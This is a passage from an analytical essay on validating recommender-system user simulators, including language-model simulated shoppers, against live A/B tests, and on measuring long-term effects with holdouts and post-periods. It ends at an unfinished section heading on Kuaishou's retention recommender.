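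Correlations based on so few policies can be misleading, especially when one policy is much worse than the rest. Suppose a simulator gives four policies scores of 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and their live scores are 0, 10, 9 and 8. The correlation is 0.94, even though the simulator ranks the last three policies in reverse order. Without the first policy, the correlation would be −1. If the first policy recommends items in random order, its poor live result was easy to guess, so predicting it is little evidence that the simulator is good.

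The near-tie at the top of Spotify's plot isn't much evidence that the simulator predicts live results either, because the agent had learned to imitate the greedy ranking. The only real test was the position of the cosine similarity policy. The simulator correctly ranked it above random order and below the agent and the greedy ranking, but this was the obvious guess, because the policy used less information about tracks and listeners than those two did.

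The simulator therefore got the rough ranking right. The size of its gains is unknown because the team converted the simulated scores to a scale from 0 to 1, so readers cannot calculate an effect ratio. The plot also has no simulated score for Spotify's production system, so readers cannot check even the sign of the simulated gain over that system. In their post, Kanoria and colleagues describe the simulated and live results as both "strongly correlated" and "directionally aligned", and the second, weaker description is the better summary.

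The team then extrapolated from the correlation to predict that a second agent, trained on the sequential model, would beat both the first agent and the greedy ranking with real listeners. This prediction is less reliable than the four points behind it, because the team trained and scored the agent on the same model, and the score could be partly due to simulator exploitation. They did not report a live test of this agent, which is a pity because it was the only one with something to gain from planning ahead.

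### YouTube Music's simulated newcomers

YouTube Music asks new users to pick artists they like from a scrolling list that changes as they pick. They can stop at any time by pressing "Done". The policy decides which artists to show. If it shows unfamiliar artists, or many similar ones, people may give up before revealing much about their tastes. Testing on real people is particularly risky here because each user goes through this process only once, so there is no chance to make up for a bad experience.

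Google's *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* simulates new users with two models. The first generates a user, starting with observable facts such as country and device, then adding favorite artists one at a time, each depending on the ones before. The team trained it on users who had gone through an earlier version of the process, counting the artists they listened to most in the following weeks as their favorites.

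The second model simulates the person's behaviour by predicting, for each artist shown, whether they select or skip the artist and whether they continue or stop. The prediction depends on their favorites, what they have done so far, how many artists they have selected and how much time they have spent. The model assumes that people look at the artists one by one, never go back and never change their minds. This assumption is less realistic on a computer, where more artists are visible at once, so the team simulated only mobile users.

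They also connected the simulated users to YouTube Music's real servers. Each simulated user gets a test account and receives artists from the same software that serves the real app, so the simulation includes the other components that affect what a newcomer sees. Researchers rarely do this, although YouTube's test on the watch page showed that a policy can improve one page while making the whole service worse. To keep the simulated users' preferences from affecting what real people see, the team stored the simulated selections separately and used them only when a request came from the simulator.

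### One new policy, measured three ways

The first real test was of a policy that favors artists whom a model of past clicks predicts the user is likely to select. The team had trained the user models only on sessions under the previous policy. They ran the new policy on simulated users, tested it live and then launched it. The table gives the changes relative to the previous policy, with 95% intervals, for one region and one type of device.

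| Measurement | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11% to 2.83%) | −1.02% (−1.74% to −0.31%) |
| Live A/B test | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05% to 3.04%) | −1.25% (−3.57% to 1.07%) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03% to 2.36%) | −0.78% (−1.15% to −0.41%) |

For the number of artists shown, the simulation agrees with the live results in every sense that applies to a single policy. The simulated, A/B test and post-launch changes are all negative, and both live figures are inside the simulated interval. The effect ratio is 0.8 against the A/B test and 1.3 against the post-launch data. Given the two intervals, the true post-launch ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.

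The results for selections are less clear. The simulated gain has the same sign as the post-launch change, with an effect ratio of about 1.2, but the opposite sign to the A/B test's estimate of −0.76%, which is outside the simulated interval. The disagreement with the A/B test is weak, because the test's own interval is wide enough to include the simulated gain. But both the simulated and post-launch intervals include zero, so the policy may have had no effect on selections.

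The team gives more weight to the post-launch figures because they are more precise. But unlike the A/B test, these figures compare different periods instead of randomly assigned groups. If people who joined after the launch were keener on music than those who joined before, selections would have risen under any policy. The team says it assumed behaviour was stable over time.

The narrower intervals, which the team also describes as a significant advantage of simulation, show only how much the result would vary with a different sample of simulated users. They don't allow for the possibility that the user model is wrong, as the team acknowledges later in the paper. With 20 million simulated users instead of 200,000, the interval would be ten times narrower. If the estimate stayed at 1.36%, the interval would run from about 1.21% to 1.51% and would no longer contain the post-launch figure of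 1.17%. The estimate would be just as accurate, but it would fail the fourth test because its stated uncertainty was too small.

The team next used the simulator to choose among three new versions of the model that predicts clicks. The best version raised click rate by 1.15% (−1.71% to 4.01%) in simulation and by 2.06% (0.20% to 3.92%) in a live test. The simulated gain had the right sign and was about 0.6 times the live gain, which fell inside the simulated interval. Google launched this version. The team did not report live results for the other two, so this case doesn't show whether the simulator ranked the three correctly.

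### Tuning one number with simulated users

The most ambitious experiment concerned a policy that scores each artist by

Score = predicted click rate + λ × coverage

where coverage is how much the artist would add to the range of music that the policy has asked the user about. A higher λ makes the policy explore more widely. Google had launched a version with λ = 0.1, and the team simulated nine other values, from 0.001 to 10, to see if any did better.

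The two values that stood out for selections were λ = 0.2, with a simulated gain of 2.35%, and λ = 0.05, with a gain of 0.84%. All nine intervals included zero. The team then tested these two values on real users, along with λ = 0.001, which had made almost no difference in simulation. They called the full live test the "launch" and divided it into three periods, treating each as a smaller live test. The table gives changes relative to λ = 0.1.

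| λ | Selected, simulated | Selected, launch | Shown, simulated | Shown, launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.07% ± 3.42 | −0.12% ± 1.88 | +0.75% ± 0.83 | −0.29% ± 0.72 |
| 0.05 | +0.84% ± 3.16 | +0.75% ± 1.22 | +0.47% ± 0.70 | −0.29% ± 0.89 |
| 0.2 | +2.35% ± 3.32 | +0.79% ± 1.98 | +0.50% ± 0.83 | +0.30% ± 1.13 |

For selections, the simulator ranked the three policies in the same order as the launch did. The three smaller live tests, each made up of a third of the launch data, gave three different orders, and only one matched the launch. The team cautiously suggests that a large simulation may rank policies better than a small live test.

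This is weak evidence. In the launch, the gains for λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 differ by only 0.04 percentage points, and their intervals extend more than a point either way, so the launch didn't establish which is better. A simulator that agrees with the launch's order may do so by chance, since a random ordering of three policies would match one time in six.

The simulator ranked the three policies incorrectly on the number of artists shown. It put λ = 0.001 first and λ = 0.05 last, but in the launch λ = 0.2 had the largest increase and the other two tied. (The team's table lists λ = 0.2 last for the launch, which conflicts with the numbers beside it, but the simulator's order is wrong either way.) The simulator also showed an increase for all three policies, while the launch showed one only for λ = 0.2. The differences are again small compared with the noise, so this failure is about as uninformative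 as the success for selections.

All the launch figures for selections lie inside the simulated intervals, which is unsurprising because the intervals are so wide. The effect ratio is 1.1 at λ = 0.05, which is nearly perfect, but 3.0 for the policy that looked best, λ = 0.2.

### Why the best simulated gain is usually too high

One should expect a large overestimate for the winning policy when choosing the best of several noisy estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is how the highest-scoring of 100 equally good policies could appear to gain 12.5% in the earlier example.

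The size of the disappointment depends on the number of options and the noise. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.48 with nine.

The interval for λ = 0.2 extends 3.32 points either way, so its standard error is 3.32 / 1.96, or about 1.7 points. If changing λ had no effect and the nine errors were independent, the best of the nine would still show an average gain of about 1.48 × 1.7 = 2.5%, slightly more than the 2.35% gain from Google's best policy.

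That calculation slightly overstates how much luck could contribute. The team compared all nine policies with the same simulated policy, λ = 0.1, so a result that was low by chance there would have raised all nine gains together without helping any one policy beat the others. If every simulation was the same size and they all used the same baseline run, the part of the standard error that differs between policies is 1.7 / √2, or 1.2 points, and noise alone would give the best policy an average gain of about 1.8%. Most of the simulated gain could still be luck. The nine gains have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which is also close to what noise alone would produce. The three highest values of λ all gave negative results, which may reflect a real effect.

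The live test of λ = 0.2 used new data, so the luck that put it first in the simulation couldn't carry over. The live gain of +0.79% is therefore a better estimate of the policy's gain than the simulated +2.35%, though the live figure is also noisy.

A simulator can exaggerate what a policy will achieve and still be useful for choosing one. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the gap between the winning option's estimated and true values from regret, which is the gap between the true value of the best option and that of the chosen one. If the launch figures were exactly true, the simulator overestimated λ = 0.2 by 1.56 points, but choosing it caused no regret relative to the other two policies that went live. In the paper's simulations, picking the option with the highest estimate did well at minimising regret, though that estimate was a poor forecast when the options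 were similar.

Engineers can improve the forecast by choosing the winner on some data and estimating its gain on other data. Berman and colleagues found that a version of this, called cross-fitting, removed bias best when the options were similar. Using separate data is particularly easy with a simulator, because engineers can run the chosen policy again on new simulated users. The YouTube Music team compared the original figure of 2.35% with the launch, so chance in the first run still affects its comparison.

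Another method is to shrink every estimate towards zero, by an amount that depends on its noise. In the simplest version,

adjusted gain = estimated gain × τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error and τ is the typical size of true gains. If changes to λ typically have true effects of about 1 point, the adjusted gain for λ = 0.2 is 2.35 × 1 / (1 + 2.9), or about 0.6%. If the typical effect is 1.5 points, it is about 1.0%. The launch figure of 0.79% is between the two, although both values of τ are only illustrative.

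*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 167 live experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Simple shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the repeat result by about 12%, and a version that applies less shrinkage to very large estimates reduced it by 21%.

Neither method corrects errors in the user model. New simulated users come from the same model as the old ones, so a policy that benefits from that model's errors will do just as well in a second run.

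### When to trust the simulator

The YouTube Music team gives two conditions for trusting a simulated result. The user model must have learned from reasonably varied data, whether the variety comes from several policies or from natural variation among users. The new policy must not be radically different from the ones that produced the data. The team says its experiments met both conditions. In support, it reports that the model predicted selections about as accurately in the post-launch logs as in its training data, with scores of 0.760 and 0.763.

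These conditions are reasonable, but requiring policies to be close to the current one limits what simulation can find, because such policies tend to have small effects, which are the hardest to detect. The launch gains for selections were all below 1%, while the simulated intervals extended about 3 points either way. With ten times as many simulated users, the intervals would extend about 1 point, and errors in the user model would then matter more.

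It is also hard to tell in advance whether a policy is close enough. The team suggests comparing the user model's internal representations of the situations the new policy creates with those of the situations in the training data, but notes that the difference may be hard to estimate. It also suggests checking whether two users whom the model represents in the same way go on to behave alike. If they don't, the representation leaves out information that affects their behavior.

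The team also points out that a live test will reveal when the simulator has overrated a policy, but a policy it underrates may never reach a live test. Live tests of the policies that did best in simulation therefore can't show how many good policies were rejected. The team included λ = 0.001 in the live test to see if simulation could rule out poor policies, but the simulator had rated that value as neutral. The worst value in simulation was λ = 10, with a loss of 2.12%, and the team did not test it on real users.

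## Language-model users checked against past A/B tests

The simulated listeners at Spotify and YouTube Music were models trained on clicks, skips and selections. Many newer simulators use large language models. Some researchers check these simulators against a company's past A/B tests. They run the same policies on simulated users and compare the results with what real users did. This costs far less than a new live test, but it only covers policies the company had already tested.

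### How a language model stands in for a user

The simplest method is to prompt an existing language model with a description of a person and a page of recommendations, and ask what the person would do next. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to build A/B Agent, a simulator that browses an imitation film site. Its prompt includes the person's age and occupation, a summary of their tastes drawn from past ratings, and memories of similar films. The simulator also receives the film posters.

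Agents like this tend to browse for longer than real people, so the team added a hand-written fatigue rule, much like the patience rule in KuaiSim. Each action uses part of a budget of 30, and actions use more of it on pages that interest the simulated user less. In the published examples, turning a page uses 2 and watching and rating a film uses 10. The developers' settings therefore largely determine how long a session can last, although the language model chooses the actions.

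The simulated users' click rate also depends heavily on the language model. For the same film recommender, they clicked on 29% of the films with GPT-4o-mini, 45% with GPT-4o and 54% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models ranked the five recommenders in the same order. Zhang and colleagues compare these scores with figures they label "Real-World", but those figures measure how well each recommender predicted held-out records of past behaviour. They did not compare A/B Agent with a live A/B test.

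Other teams train the language model on records of real sessions. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), from Toyota's software company Woven, does this in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next page from the current page and an action. For example, it learns that clicking on a product opens its details. It then learns from human choices. At each step of a recorded session, the team samples three other actions that are plausible according to the model, and the model writes an explanation of why the person's actual choice was better. The team then trains the model to produce both the explanation and the choice.

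On a public set of shopping sessions, AlignUSER predicted the person's exact next action 51% of the time, compared with 22% for GPT-4.1 with prompting alone. Without the comparisons in the second stage, its accuracy was 37%.

### Replaying one test at UserArena

*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simulated shoppers predict individual actions and, separately, what happens when a company changes its policy. The team, which included researchers from Alibaba, rebuilt the pages of a large Asian shopping site from 64,729 recorded sessions. A simulated shopper can scroll, open products, add them to a cart or buy them, including products that the real shopper ignored.

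The team's own simulator, OPTD, starts from a small language model with 2 billion parameters. A much larger model summarises what the shopper seemed to want in each complete training session, leaving out specific products, prices and the outcome. A "teacher" copy of the small model gets this summary, while a "student" copy gets only what the shopper could have known at that point. The student writes a short reason and an action, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. This lets the student learn from where the whole session was heading without needing information about the future when it is used. The method also limits how far the summary can change the teacher's probabilities, so that the student doesn't learn to imitate guesses it has no basis for making.

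For the A/B test, the team used two ranking policies that the site had already compared on live traffic. They assigned 5,000 simulated users to each policy and calculated the effect ratio for the percentage-point difference in clicks per product view.

The comparison included AlignUSER and three other methods that train language models on shopping records: Shop-R1, Customer-R1 and STA. It also included the small model before training and two general-purpose OpenAI models.

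| Simulator | Effect ratio |
|---|---|
| OPTD | 0.713 |
| STA | 0.297 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 |
| AlignUSER | 0.020 |
| Small model without training | 0.004 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.576 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.154 |

The policy that had won the live test also came out ahead in every simulator, but AlignUSER and the untrained model hardly responded to the change, while the two GPT-6 models exaggerated its effect. The version of AlignUSER in this test used a smaller language model than the original, so its result may understate what the method can do.

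Zhao and colleagues rank the simulators by how far their ratios are from 1, so the untrained model (0.996 away) ranks ahead of GPT-6 Luna (1.154 away). But GPT-6 Luna would be more useful to an engineer deciding which policy to launch, because it clearly identified the winner. If it doubled every effect, the engineer could also halve its forecasts, but checking that the exaggeration is that consistent would take several past tests.

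### Why matching the average click rate is not enough

Suppose real users click on 5.0% of products under the old policy and 5.2% under the new one. One simulator gives 5.1% for both. It is off by only 0.1 percentage points each time, but its effect ratio is 0 because it shows no difference between the policies. Another simulator gives 8.0% and 8.2%. It is off by 3 points each time, but the errors cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, so its effect ratio is a perfect 1.

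UserArena's results show a similar pattern. In the single-session tests, Customer-R1's click rate was 0.023 away from the real one and STA's was 0.108 away, but STA recovered more of the policy effect. Although the two comparisons define the click rate slightly differently, they are good evidence that developers shouldn't choose a simulator for comparing policies by how closely its average click rate matches the real one.

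A simulator doesn't have to predict each person well to estimate a policy's effect. OPTD got only 32% of next decisions right, averaged over types of action and excluding scrolling. It was much better at predicting the policy's effect, where mistakes about individuals can cancel out.

The ratio of 0.713 is not precise to three decimal places. Zhao and colleagues publish neither the size of the live effect nor confidence intervals for the ratios. Suppose the new policy raised the live click rate from 5.0% to 5.1%, and each simulated user saw 50 products, for 250,000 views per policy. The simulated difference would then have a 95% margin of about ±0.12 percentage points, or more if each user's clicks are correlated. Dividing by the live difference of 0.1 points gives the effect ratio a margin of about ±1.2, which is wider than the gap between OPTD and AlignUSER. If the live effect were 0.5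 points, the ratio's margin would be about ±0.24, and OPTD's lead over the other trained simulators would be fairly convincing.

The test also covered only one pair of policies. A simulator that usually recovers 70% of an effect could score 0.7 on a single pair, and so could one whose ratios range from −1 to 3 across pairs. OPTD scored best of the eight simulators, so luck probably raised its score a little.

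### Fifty-five tests on a food platform

A larger set of past tests can show whether a simulator is consistent. AlignUSER's developers used 55 past A/B tests from a large food-recommendation platform. Each test compared several recommendation strategies, mainly by the average number of pages a user visited. The team ran the strategies on simulated users and calculated the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real results. This statistic compares the order of two lists, ignoring the sizes of the gaps, and ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite orders.

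AlignUSER beat older simulators on this measure, and a version with a more elaborate memory did best. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, uses the same 55 tests to evaluate a simulator called ContextSim. ContextSim generates a daily life for each simulated user, with a schedule, places, moods and a budget, and uses it to determine when and why that user opens the app. It also had a higher correlation than the older simulators it was compared with. Both papers show the correlations in charts and report that the improvements are statistically significant.

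ContextSim sensibly gave each simulated user only information from before the test began. However, the outcomes of all 55 tests already existed while the team was building and comparing simulators. Forecasts published before a live test starts would be stronger evidence, because nobody could adjust the simulator to fit the outcome.

The correlation may also be a poor measure of how well the simulator chooses between policies. Bougie and colleagues describe it as comparing simulated and real outcomes across the tests, which suggests that they compared page counts, not differences between strategies. Suppose each test had two strategies, and page counts varied much more between tests than within them. A simulator could then rank the 55 tests correctly but pick the wrong winner in every one, and its Spearman correlation across the 110 strategies would still be 0.9995. A better measure would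 be how often the simulator picks the winner, or the correlation between simulated and real differences.

The live data would limit even that measure. Bougie and colleagues say each test involved thousands of user sessions. If the standard deviation of pages visited is about as large as the average, a test with 5,000 users per group can reliably detect only changes of about 5.7% or more. Many of the winners in the live tests may therefore have won by chance, and no simulator could have predicted those.

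### Settings chosen with ContextSim

The team also used ContextSim's simulated users to rank candidate settings for a real recommender, deployed the top-ranked settings, and measured engagement in the logs. They did the same with an older simulator, SimUSER, and with a standard accuracy score calculated from past data.

| How the team chose the settings | Share of items viewed | Likes per user | Satisfaction |
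|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.521 | 5.44 | 3.82 |
| Accuracy on past data | 0.535 | 5.52 | 3.86 |
| SimUSER | 0.561 | 5.80 | 4.09 |
| ContextSim | 0.589 | 6.12 | 4.24 |

If these numbers are right, choosing settings with simulated users raised viewing by 13% and likes by 12.5%, far more than the 0.2% to 1% gains that YouTube typically reported. But Bougie and colleagues don't say how many users saw each version, for how long, or whether they assigned users at random. If the versions ran one after another, a change in the season or the catalogue could explain part of the difference.

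The figures for the existing system also closely resemble a set of simulated results in the AlignUSER paper, in which simulated film viewers using a recommender called MultVAE had a view share of 0.521, gave 5.31 likes and had a satisfaction of 3.82. The two sets of results are also within 2% of each other on the remaining two measures, the share of items liked and the page on which users left. This may be a coincidence, but it would be surprising for real users of a deployed system and simulated film viewers to behave so similarly on five measures. The results need an explanation, and ideally a proper A/B test, before anyone treats them as a live success.

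### Training a recommender against a language model

In all of these checks, the policies existed before they were tested on simulated users. *SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a recommender by reinforcement learning on conversations with a language model acting as a shopper. The recommender, itself a language model, receives a shopping request and can search a catalogue, inspect products, look up the shopper's past preferences, ask a question or recommend something. If it recommends the wrong product, the simulated shopper explains what is missing, and the recommender can try again.

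On a set of Amazon shopping queries, training raised the share of requests that ended with a correct recommendation from 21.2% to 24.1%. The trained recommender also recovered from a wrong first recommendation 4.3% of the time, up from 1.9% before training.

The team then replaced Qwen3.6-Plus, the language model that had simulated the shopper, with two other models. The success rate was 22.4% with Kimi K2.6 and 26.4% with GLM-5.1. This 4-point difference is larger than the 2.9 points gained from training, but both are small for a test of 901 requests, where each success rate has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The results don't show how well the recommender would do with real shoppers, who might behave like any of these models or none of them.

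SimRec is partly protected against simulator exploitation because most of its reward depends on whether the final product is on the dataset's list of correct answers and how highly the recommender's searches ranked those answers. The simulated shopper doesn't know the list and has no say in the reward, so the recommender can't raise its score by talking the shopper into accepting a bad product. It could still learn to depend on unusually helpful replies, whereas a real shopper might just leave. In a related comparison, the success rate was 18.7% with a simulated shopper that always gave the same one-sentence rejection, and 20.6% when the recommender's own model also played the shopper. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simulated responses may not capture real behaviour, and leave a test with real users for future work.

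*RecoWorld*, proposed by researchers at Meta (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), lacks this protection. Its simulated users scroll through a feed and, when they are about to leave, say what they would prefer to see. The recommender responds with a new list, and its reward is based on measures such as the total time the simulated user spends. A policy would therefore gain directly from any error that keeps simulated users in the feed longer than real ones.

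RecoWorld presents a blueprint and reports no experiments. It expresses the hope that simulation will let companies "aggressively test bold, radically different strategies". The YouTube Music team warned against trusting a simulator for policies of that kind.

### Why finished tests cannot settle the question

Policies in finished A/B tests are a poor sample of the policies that training might produce. Engineers chose them because they expected real users to like them, and usually made only modest changes to an existing system. Training instead selects policies for scoring well in the simulator, so it finds simulator errors that the tested policies rarely trigger.

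Suppose real and simulated users both click on nearly every product 5% of the time they see it. The exception is one product in a thousand, whose description happens to make the language model click more often. Simulated users click on these products 30% of the time, but real users only 2%. An ordinary policy shows them one time in a thousand, so its click rate is 5.03% in the simulator and 5.00% in reality. That difference is too small to notice, and the simulator could agree with every past A/B test. A policy trained in the simulator would learn to show only these products, and its click rate would be 30% in the simulator and 2% with real users.

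Language models may well have such preferences. In one experiment, ContextSim's team changed the brand name of a skincare product from Neutrogena to the invented "Neutrovia" and kept everything else the same. After ten rounds, the product had 332 likes from simulated users instead of 468. Real shoppers also prefer brands they know, but the team didn't measure by how much. If the language model's preference is stronger than theirs, a policy trained on it would recommend famous brands too often. Checking a simulator against last year's tests wouldn't reveal this unless one of those tests had varied the share of famous brands.

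Bougie and colleagues, who developed AlignUSER, warn that it may extrapolate poorly to situations that people rarely reach. The ContextSim paper notes that optimising policies that influence users over time may require modelling how preferences change. Comparing several language models would help to find errors that differ between them, but the models learn from much of the same text and may have the same preferences. The convincing test is to deploy a policy trained in the simulator, as Shi and colleagues did at Taobao.

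### Models that predict only the next response

Policies trained on simpler models of users have passed live tests. Kuaishou's OneRec, a generative recommender introduced in 2025, produces a list of videos directly instead of retrieving and ranking candidates in separate stages. A viewer sees only one list per request, so the logs can't show which of two lists that viewer would have preferred. Kuaishou therefore trained a reward model to predict the response to lists that nobody saw, and trained OneRec to favour lists with higher predicted scores. The company reported that OneRec raised watch time in its main feed by about 1.6%. That gain was for the complete system, so it can't be credited to the reward model alone.

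The reward model simulates users in the sense that it returns responses to recommendations no real user has seen, and a policy can exploit its errors. Kuaishou's engineers later considered it a limitation to rely only on reward models, and trained OneRec's successor on real viewers' responses as well. This is a reasonable precaution against exploitation, but it doesn't show that exploitation had happened.

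In another sense, the model is much less than a simulated user. Like Spotify's listener model that ignores order, it predicts only immediate responses. It doesn't simulate boredom, leaving or returning the next day, so a policy has no later effects to plan for. If such models count as simulated users, so does almost any click predictor, and most recommenders have been trained on simulated users for years.

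OneRec's live gain is evidence that a company can improve a policy with predicted responses to a single list. It provides no evidence that a simulator can predict users' behavior over many visits, which a far-sighted policy needs to learn from.

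## What the live tests show about long-term effects

A far-sighted policy gives up some reward now to get more later, so a live test has to last long enough for the later reward to arrive. But researchers use "long-term" to mean at least four different things, and engineers have often trained a policy for one and tested it on another.

### Four meanings of "long-term"

Suppose users of a video app visit five days a week and watch for 30 minutes each time. A new policy favors serials that end on cliffhangers. Visits lengthen to 36 minutes, but users find them tiring and come only four days a week.

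The return within a session, in minutes watched, rises by 20%, but the weekly return falls by 4%, from 150 minutes to 144. Retention falls more sharply, from 71% of users active on a typical day to 57%.

Finally, an effect may persist after the company withdraws the policy. If visits go back to 30 minutes but users still come only four days a week, they watch 120 minutes a week, 20% less than people who never had the policy. This policy would look like a clear success in a week-long test of minutes per visit.

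### What each test measured

SlateQ's simulation measured long-term value as cumulative reward within one session, while the live policy learned from engagement added up over several days of visits. The live test measured total engagement time, which can rise because people stay longer or because they come more often. Ie and colleagues report that users of the new policy had sessions with greater engagement time, but they give no retention figures.

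The paper on Sim2Rec, DiDi's policy for driver bonuses, has "long-term user engagement" in its title. Chen and colleagues describe this as users' desire to stay and keep active on a platform, which sounds like retention. But they calculate it as the sum of each day's instant rewards, leaving out delayed metrics to simplify the problem. The seven-day live test had the strength of measuring roughly what the policy had learned to maximise, but a week is too short to show whether drivers stay with DiDi.

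The table compares the simulator-based work with three projects that trained policies on real traffic. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes RLUR, which Kuaishou trained to bring users back sooner. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google policy rewarded for early user behaviour that tends to precede frequent visits. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests another Google policy, which shows more new and little-known videos.

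| Policy | What training or simulation rewarded | What the live test measured | Length of test | Users followed after withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlateQ (YouTube) | Engagement over several days of visits; in simulation, one session | Total engagement time | 3 weeks | None reported |
| Virtual Taobao | Purchases within one search | Purchases per page view, sales | Not stated | None reported |
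| Sim2Rec (DiDi) | Daily orders minus bonus costs, over at most 5 simulated days | Average daily reward | 7 days | None reported |
| Spotify's playlist agent | Tracks completed in one session | Completions and skips per session | 1 week | None reported |
| YouTube Music's sign-up policies | Artists selected and shown in one simulated sign-up | The same, with real newcomers | One sign-up per user | None reported |
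| RLUR (Kuaishou) | Time until the next visit, plus immediate engagement | App opens, daily users, retention | Over 100 days | None reported |
| Google's early-behaviour rewards | Engagement, with a bonus for variety or a quick return | Enjoyment, visiting frequency | Not stated | None reported |
| Google's exploration policy | Completed videos, with a preference for uncertain ones | Satisfied daily users | 6 weeks | None reported |

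The simulator-based tests mostly measured returns within a session or over a few days. Only the work on real traffic reports retention. The last column is empty partly because companies launch the policies that win and have no reason to withdraw them. The gap extends beyond these companies. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), a paper on a research platform for news, says that little or no published research considers how long an intervention takes to affect users' experience, or how long the effect lasts afterwards.

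### How often a short test misleads

A short test is still informative if later effects usually resemble early ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and long run. Microsoft, for example, had looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

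The exceptions matter for recommenders because some involve content quality. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or sensational. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook, by contrast, removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

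The published SlateQ test ended before the point at which the YouTube result reversed. SlateQ's gain may well have continued. But planning ahead is most useful when better content lowers engagement at first, as with the clips and documentaries in the earlier example, and a three-week result is least reliable in those cases.

Effects can also grow or shrink over time without changing sign. Pinterest tested notification badges for over a year, and the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. Many platforms see such novelty effects in the first days of a test, and one platform at the workshop discards the first few days of data. Sim2Rec's 6.9% gain came entirely from the first week, so part of it could be drivers' initial reaction to different bonuses. In contrast, when the music service Pandora varied the number of ads, effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

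Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. Participants thought that the literature overstates reversals because they make interesting stories. But few companies run long tests, and the long tests they do run are unrepresentative, since teams usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large. There is little public evidence on how effects typically develop.

### Holdouts and post-periods

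The simplest way to see later effects is to launch the new policy but keep a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old one. This measures the effect of having the new policy for months or years, as in the Facebook experiment, where the group treated differently from everyone else got the weaker ranking. It doesn't show whether the users have changed, because the two groups still get different recommendations.

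In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), of Google's search-ads team, studied how seeing ads makes people less inclined to click on later ones ("ads blindness") or more inclined ("sightedness"). They could not measure this learning just by tracking the gap between two groups over time, because the season or an update to the search engine could also change the gap, often by more than the learning did.

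Their main solution was to add a post-period, when both groups got the same ads for a while after the test. Any remaining difference had to come from the groups' earlier experience. The team also gave both groups the same treatment before the test, to check that they started out alike.

Suppose people normally click on 10 ads per 100 searches, and a new design with more ads raises this to 12 on the first day. Three months later, the figure is 11. Users may have learned to ignore ads, or people may click less at that time of year. Google then returns everyone to the old design. If the group that saw more ads now clicks on 9.5 per 100 searches, and the group that had the old design throughout clicks on 10, the extra ads have made people about 5% less likely to click.

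A post-period can't measure learning until the test is over, which can take months. The team therefore added a second group that also gets the new design but consists of a new random set of users each day. These users have had the old design on almost all other days. Suppose they click on 11.6 ads per 100 searches on the day when the long-exposed group clicks on 11. Both groups see the same design on the same day, so the gap of 0.6 measures learning so far. The rest of the drop, from 12 to 11.6, comes from the season or other changes.

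The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click drifted towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the main driver was the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, including the pages the ads led to. Google used the results to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages over about two years. A short test would have favored more ads, because the extra clicks come at once and the drop in people's willingness to click builds up later.

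An exponential curve also gives a rough idea of how much a short test misses. If an effect reaches half its final size after h days, then after t days it has reached

share of final effect = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

Workshop participants estimated h at about a month for the effect of ranking changes on daily users of social media. If the curve applies there too, a seven-day test would capture about 15% of the final effect, a three-week test 38% and a three-month test 88%. Drivers and YouTube viewers may respond faster or slower, but a week or two is too short to measure retention well.

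Long tests bring their own errors, and Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that these can outweigh the true effect. Many tests identify users by cookies, small files stored in the browser, and people who delete their cookies may land in the other group. Another problem is survivorship bias. Suppose half of an app's users watch for 60 minutes a day and half for 10, and a bad policy drives away all the light users. The average among those who remain rises from 35 minutes to 60, but the average across everyone originally assigned to the policy falls to 30.

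A post-period is also harder to interpret for a recommender than for ads. A personalised policy chooses items partly from the user's history, which the earlier policy helped to create. If one group spent three months watching documentaries, a policy applied to both groups afterwards will recommend more documentaries to that group. A remaining difference could therefore reflect a change in the users themselves or only in their recorded histories. Google's design can show that an effect persists, but separating these causes would also require showing both groups the same items.

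### Kuaishou's retention recommender

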